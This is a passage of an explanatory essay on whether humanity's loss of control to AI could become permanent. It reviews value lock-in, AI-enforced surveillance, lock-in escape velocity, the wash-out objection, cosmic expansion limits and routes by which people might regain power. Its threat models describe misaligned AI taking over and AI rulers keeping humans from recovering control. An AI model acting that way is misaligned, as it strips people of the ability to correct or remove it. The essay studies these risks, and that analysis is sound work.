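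It is uncertain how many people support handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety favour it, and says that the general public strongly opposes it. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay, so her figure is closer to an impression than a survey. Williams also reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied in late November that he or the company supports handover, but thinks that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements reasonably suggest otherwise.

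In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) believes that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer. He considers the alternatives he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligent AI at all. Sparrow also recommends not building it, based on his account of freedom. If the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, people lose their freedom as soon as a superintelligence they can't stop exists, even before it makes any decisions for them.

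## Why the loss could be permanent

Step 6 is the claim that nobody can reverse the loss. A loss of control that people undo after 40 years does far less harm than one that lasts as long as the stars shine. A long future doesn't by itself make permanent loss inevitable.

### What time does by itself

As the first section showed, a constant yearly risk of losing control makes the loss almost certain eventually, but a risk that shrinks fast enough doesn't. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of losing control at least once is 63 per cent over 1,000 years and about 99.995 per cent over 10,000. Thorstad (2023) shows in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that humanity would have to bring the risk of extinction down to roughly two in a million per century to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years. Many people who think the far future should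 guide today's decisions put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent.

Suppose instead that the risk is 10 per cent in the first century and halves in every century after that. The chance that people never lose control is then

$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times 0.9875 \times \dots \approx 0.81$$

According to the Time of Perils hypothesis, risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level. If this is true, a very long future adds little to the danger.

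People might also regain control after losing it. Let *a* be the yearly chance of losing control while they have it, and *b* the yearly chance of regaining it once they have lost it. If both stay constant, losses and recoveries balance in the long run, and the share of time that people spend without control is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

With *a* at 0.1 per cent and *b* at 1 per cent, people spend 9 per cent of the time without control. If *b* is only 0.01 per cent, the share rises to 91 per cent. It reaches 100 per cent only if *b* is zero. The loss is then an absorbing state, which people can enter but never leave.

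A loss can also be permanent without *b* being exactly zero. Suppose the chance of recovery is 10 per cent in the first century and halves every century, because the new rulers keep strengthening their position. Multiplying as before gives an 81 per cent chance that people never recover. But if the chance stays constant at any level above zero, recovery comes eventually. At 0.01 per cent a year, people have an even chance of regaining control within about 6,900 years, a short time compared with a billion years. Step 6 therefore needs a reason to think that the chance of recovery would be zero or keep shrinking.

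"Permanent" here has to mean something like "for most of the time in which anybody could have had control", because no ruler lasts literally forever. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, a physics paper on the far future, finds eternal life implausible in any universe, though it leaves open some exotic ways around the physical limits.

### What lock-in means

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed case that something could stay fixed for so long. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They call a feature of the future locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterwards.

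Human extinction fits this definition. So does the departure of independent groups of colonists in different directions, if nobody can ever coordinate them again. Their societies may keep changing, but they can no longer form a common government.

Under Ord's definition, key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who *could* make a change, which is unclear when an agent's designers have made it dislike changing. They admit that their own definition treats a rash decision to fix somebody's current opinions the same as the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and remains open to argument.

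The most important case for step 6 is global value lock-in, after which everyone with power holds values from a much smaller range than before and is very unlikely to adopt others. A lock-in that ends before the universe does still counts if it lasts millions of years and greatly affects how good the future is.

### Keeping a goal unchanged

To pursue one goal for millions of years, an institution would first have to remember what the goal was. Writing helps, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understood the goal and consult it about cases nobody had foreseen.

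Computers can protect such a record against small errors by keeping several copies and going with the majority. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a chance *p* of going wrong in a year, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have gone wrong:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If *p* is 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance is 0.001 per cent, and with 13 it is about one in 60 billion. If a machine also repairs the damaged copies every year, 13 copies give the digit a 98 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. Without repairs, each copy has a 50 per cent chance of being damaged within 69 years, and voting no longer helps. Modern codes achieve the same protection with much less storage. A similar method works for calculations if several machines do each step and pass on the most common result.

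These figures assume that errors occur independently, which isn't true when a meteorite hits a data centre. The institution would spread its copies around the world so that only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Ord puts the risk to humanity from natural disasters at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. But Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to last much longer, because asteroids and large volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by raising dust that blocks sunlight for years, and machines could run on nuclear power in the meantime.

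It is harder to keep the institution committed to the goal. An AI system that governs a changing world has to learn, and learning may change its goals even if its computer never makes an error. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. For each important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and give it only the information it needs. It could also start several copies and give them the evidence in different orders, to check that the order doesn't affect the answer. Systems that do routine work could return to a tested state often, and systems that have learned less could supervise those that have learned more.

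Voting among copies protects well against random drift. If each copy independently has a 10 per cent chance of going astray, a vote among nine goes wrong less than once in 1,000 times. But if one argument in ten would mislead every copy, the vote goes wrong one time in ten, however many copies take part. To prevent this, the institution could keep its systems away from such arguments, or even stop all philosophy and new technology. Stopping new technology too early could be fatal in the long run, because the society might never leave the Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years.

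Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence solid and the argument about stable motivation less certain. They know of no convincing objection to it but can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could stay stable that long by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

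They also mention that everyone who reflects for long enough might reach the same moral views. That would limit which values could last, because a society could keep different views only by refusing to reflect.

### Stopping anyone who might interfere

An institution that can keep its goal must still survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume it starts with uncontested military and economic power. If AI systems did all its essential work, strikes and mutinies could not bring it down, for the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give.

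It could also watch everybody. At 2022 prices, computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so a full-time AI guard for one person would have cost about $88,000 a year. Guards for eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's annual output. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If that continued, a guard would cost $88 a year after 12 to 39 years.

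Finnveden and colleagues doubt that surveillance would need to go so far. The institution might only need to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. People could be free in most other ways, and could even vote if the institution's goal allowed it.

All of this assumes that someone has learned to build AI systems with reliably stable goals. The institution wouldn't need superhuman systems, and with no competitors it could use slow and expensive methods. But Finnveden and colleagues don't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after misaligned AI took over. A system that came to power because its makers couldn't control its goals might not know how to control its successors' goals either, though it would have a lot of time to work on the problem.

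### Whether anyone would want it

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that they could not alter if they changed their minds.

People might have reasons to build a very stable government. Stability doesn't have to be complete from the start, so a government could first plan for a few decades and add to its defences later. AI could also speed up political and technical change. If change came 50 times faster, a ruler with 40 years to live would face 2,000 years' worth of change at today's pace, and would need a government about as durable as the longest-lasting empires just to die peacefully in office.

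MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, goes further and argues that events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to have extremely long-lasting effects. He thinks several of the things that have always kept history moving could come to an end:

- *Institutions change as people reinterpret their rules.* A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the army and police, and consult the original version whenever a dispute arose. This would be like asking James Madison what he meant by a clause.
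- *Rulers die.* Digital minds need not, and medicine might greatly extend human lives.
- *Children disagree with their parents.* Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their designers will choose their preferences. The subjects of a dictator might sincerely approve of the regime, which would then have no need to spy on them.
- *People change their minds.* Someone with precise control over their own brain could make a belief unshakeable, perhaps to prove their loyalty to a religion or party.
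- *Inventions upset the balance of power.* This would end once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything there was to discover.
- *Outsiders interfere.* They could not do so if one group ruled the world, or if defence were so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anybody.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add the possibility of reliable lie detection, which would help a regime identify supporters who had stopped believing in it. They also expect that AI could let people make binding commitments with no end date.

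The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Long lives, for example, may matter less than they seem to. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

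Copying a ruler would also be a less reliable way to preserve a regime than designing AI systems to share one impersonal goal. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself, and thinks that such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone. But human goals are partly selfish, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of one person could fight because each wants its own happiness.

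### Lock-in escape velocity

A government that can secure its power for only ten years may still keep it forever. It could use those ten years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

How long the government lasts depends on how its chance of failure changes between periods. If the chance is 10 per cent in the first ten years and halves in each longer period that follows, the government has an 81 per cent chance of never falling. If it stays at 10 per cent in each of these lengthening periods, the government will eventually fall, but it still has about a 6 per cent chance of surviving 27 periods, or about 1.3 billion years. If it stays at 10 per cent per *decade*, the government has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting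 500 years. Most governments in history have been closer to this last case, and the ability to keep lengthening the time between failures would be new.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. If the future could turn out either very well or very badly, with even odds, events that shifted the odds to 79 to 21 in either direction would reduce the variance by that much. So his estimate is much weaker than a prediction that the future will be settled by 2100. He also attributes most of the reduction to things other than extinction or disempowerment by AI, such as which country leads the world when AGI arrives.

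### The wash-out objection

MacAskill wrote his essay to answer the objection that the effects of what people do now will "wash out" over long enough periods, as later events overwhelm them. This objection also counts against step 6, because later events might overwhelm the effects of a loss of control too.

Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can be justified in believing that any action available today will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. One of his arguments is that small risks compound over time. Suppose people lock in good values that have only a 1 per cent chance of coming undone in each million years. Those values then have about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. He also doubts that people can bind creative, intelligent successors to today's values for ever, and suspects that a very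 rigid system would cope badly with surprises.

MacAskill replies that past upheaval is a poor guide to the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. If most sources of change disappear, history could settle in a similar way.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the risk of losing the values falls over time. Schwitzgebel treats it as constant, while MacAskill's mechanisms are reasons to expect it to fall. If the 1 per cent risk in Schwitzgebel's example halved every million years, the values would have a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Neither Schwitzgebel nor MacAskill has direct evidence, since no human institution has lasted even 10,000 years.

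Schwitzgebel also argues that people can't tell which actions would be good for the world in a billion years, and he applies this even to preventing human extinction. That doubt is separate from doubt about permanence, because human extinction could be permanent for humans even if nobody knew whether it would make the distant future better or worse.

People who make the wash-out objection often treat extinction as the one exception. MacAskill thinks even extinction may leave the future less empty than it seems. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of space at around 50 per cent. Together, these estimates leave roughly a one-in-four chance that nobody takes humanity's place. For step 6, this matters a great deal to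 how much value extinction would destroy, though it makes no difference to the people who died.

### Space settlement as a point of no return

If one group reaches most of the universe's resources first, latecomers may never get a share. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how much energy this would take. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors and collectors around the Sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels and takes only 31 years, because new collectors supply the energy to build more. The collectors then power launchers that send self-copying probes directly to every galaxy within reach.

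The table shows how long the launchers would need all the collected energy. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors capture a third of the Sun's output and that the launchers waste half of that. Each probe carries a rocket to slow down on arrival.

| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
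| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The replicator is the part of the probe that builds copies of itself. The 30-gram figure is speculative. Armstrong and Sandberg chose it partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, though an acorn can draw on soil and air. The 500-tonne figure comes from a cautious 1980 design. Even with that design, the launches would take only thousands of years, far less than the billions of years of travel that would follow. Their calculation shows that an advanced civilisation could settle space using few of its resources, but it isn't a prediction that one will.

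Probes can still be recalled for some time after launch. Suppose a probe leaves at 80 per cent of light speed and people change their minds ten years later. It is then eight light-years away, and a radio message would take another 40 years to reach it. If its designers made it obey such messages, it will stop. If it belongs to somebody else, people would have to send a faster probe after it, which would take about 42 years to catch up at 99 per cent of light speed.

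Over greater distances, the expansion of the universe sets a firm limit. Light that leaves the Milky Way today can only ever reach places that are now within about 16.6 billion light-years. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats this distance as a budget. A probe that travels to a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of light speed uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Every message between the colony and home then uses up another *R*. The share of the final civilisation that can exchange at least *n* messages with home, starting with one from the colony, is therefore

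$$\frac{1}{(1+vn)^3}$$

If the civilisation expands at 80 per cent of light speed, only 17 per cent of it can ever send a message home, and only 6 per cent can also get a reply. At about 26 per cent of light speed, half of it can send a message home. People on Earth could never learn of a problem in most of a fast-expanding civilisation, let alone correct it.

Gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together, so no such limit applies within that group. The nearest large galaxy outside it could exchange about 2,770 messages with home, though each would take at least six million years to arrive.

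Olson also uses this limit to qualify Bostrom's point that a superintelligence which cared only about its home planet would still collect resources from the rest of the cosmos. Colonies that can't send a message home can't send anything else, so such a system would gain nothing from them and would presumably stop expanding. Expansion would continue if each colony had its own reason to settle the next galaxy, even if values changed from one generation of colonies to the next.

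MacAskill adds that whoever reaches a star system first may be able to keep it indefinitely if stars are easy to defend. The first distribution of star systems, whether through a race, an auction or a treaty, would then shape everything that followed. This could make permanent what Bales calls disenfranchisement, in which people might still run the Earth but nothing beyond it.

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that a galactic civilisation would almost inevitably destroy itself unless it had extremely strong and widespread government, because any of hundreds of thousands of independent settlements might start a catastrophe that spread through the galaxy. If 100,000 settlements each had a one-in-a-billion chance of starting one in any year, the chance that at least one would do so within 10,000 years would be 63 per cent. It is unclear whether some of the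 paper's examples, such as a collapse of the vacuum, are physically possible. If such a catastrophe is possible, the settlers would have a strong reason to set up a common authority before they scattered, and that would itself be a kind of lock-in.

### What could give people control back

A regime can end without people getting their power back. When one dynasty replaces another, the peasants usually remain peasants. The loss in step 6 could therefore be permanent even if no AI system kept its goals for long.

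Suppose AI systems rule and their goals drift, so that they adopt a new goal every 10,000 years on average. If one new goal in 100 included handing power back to people, people would wait about a million years for it. If only one in a million did, they would wait about ten billion years, by which time the Earth would probably no longer exist. So drift helps people only if goals fairly often drift toward caring about human control. If the systems also compete, such goals may become even rarer, because sharing power uses resources.

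Conflict among the ruling AI systems offers people a somewhat better chance of regaining control. A losing faction might want human allies, but only while people still had something to offer. A war between AI systems could also kill the people it might otherwise have freed.

Collapse offers a better chance of recovery where nobody is trying to stop humans from regaining control, as in gradual disempowerment. If machines ran everything and then broke down, the survivors would be back in charge, provided they could feed themselves and still had some of the necessary skills. Those skills would fade over generations, so the chance of recovery would probably be highest soon after the loss. As that chance shrinks, the loss can become permanent without anybody intending it.

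Aliens could defeat even a perfectly stable regime if they were stronger when the two civilisations first met. According to the models that Finnveden and colleagues consider best, that meeting is probably billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have cut off all but the nearest few dozen galaxies, and a regime that ruled its own group of galaxies would then be safe from outsiders. Even if aliens defeated the regime before then, there is little reason to expect them to give the Earth back to humans.

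If humans are extinct, none of these events would bring them back unless someone chose to recreate them from stored records. Extinction is therefore nearly irreversible, whatever happens to the agents that caused it. If humans survive, their loss of control is much less certain to be permanent, because every one of these routes would have to stay closed or close quickly enough.

### Giving up good lock-in as well

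The more likely it is that no arrangement can last, the less likely it is that people's control can be made secure. If drift and conflict eventually break every tyranny, they will also break every constitution that protects people from tyranny. Humanity would then repeatedly lose and regain control for as long as it survived, spending a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time without it. That is better than permanent loss, but any of the repeated periods of misrule could end in extinction.

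If lasting arrangements are possible, it matters which kind comes first. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent for a permanent bad state and 0.3 per cent for a permanent good one, society has a one in four chance of ending up in the bad state. If people refuse every permanent arrangement, including good ones, and the yearly chance of the bad state doesn't fall, society will eventually enter the bad state.

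This is a reason to make some protections last, such as a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. It is also a reason to be careful, since people who think they are locking in something good may be wrong. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the best institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An AI system that enforced such a constitution could also expire unless people chose to renew it. That would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would give opponents of a good constitution a regular chance to end it.

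Such an institution would still have to make some rules permanent. It could not let a majority vote to abolish voting, or let one group create billions of AI voters certain to agree with it. Somebody would have to decide in advance who counts as a voter and how much anyone may shape another's opinions, while people still have little experience with either problem.
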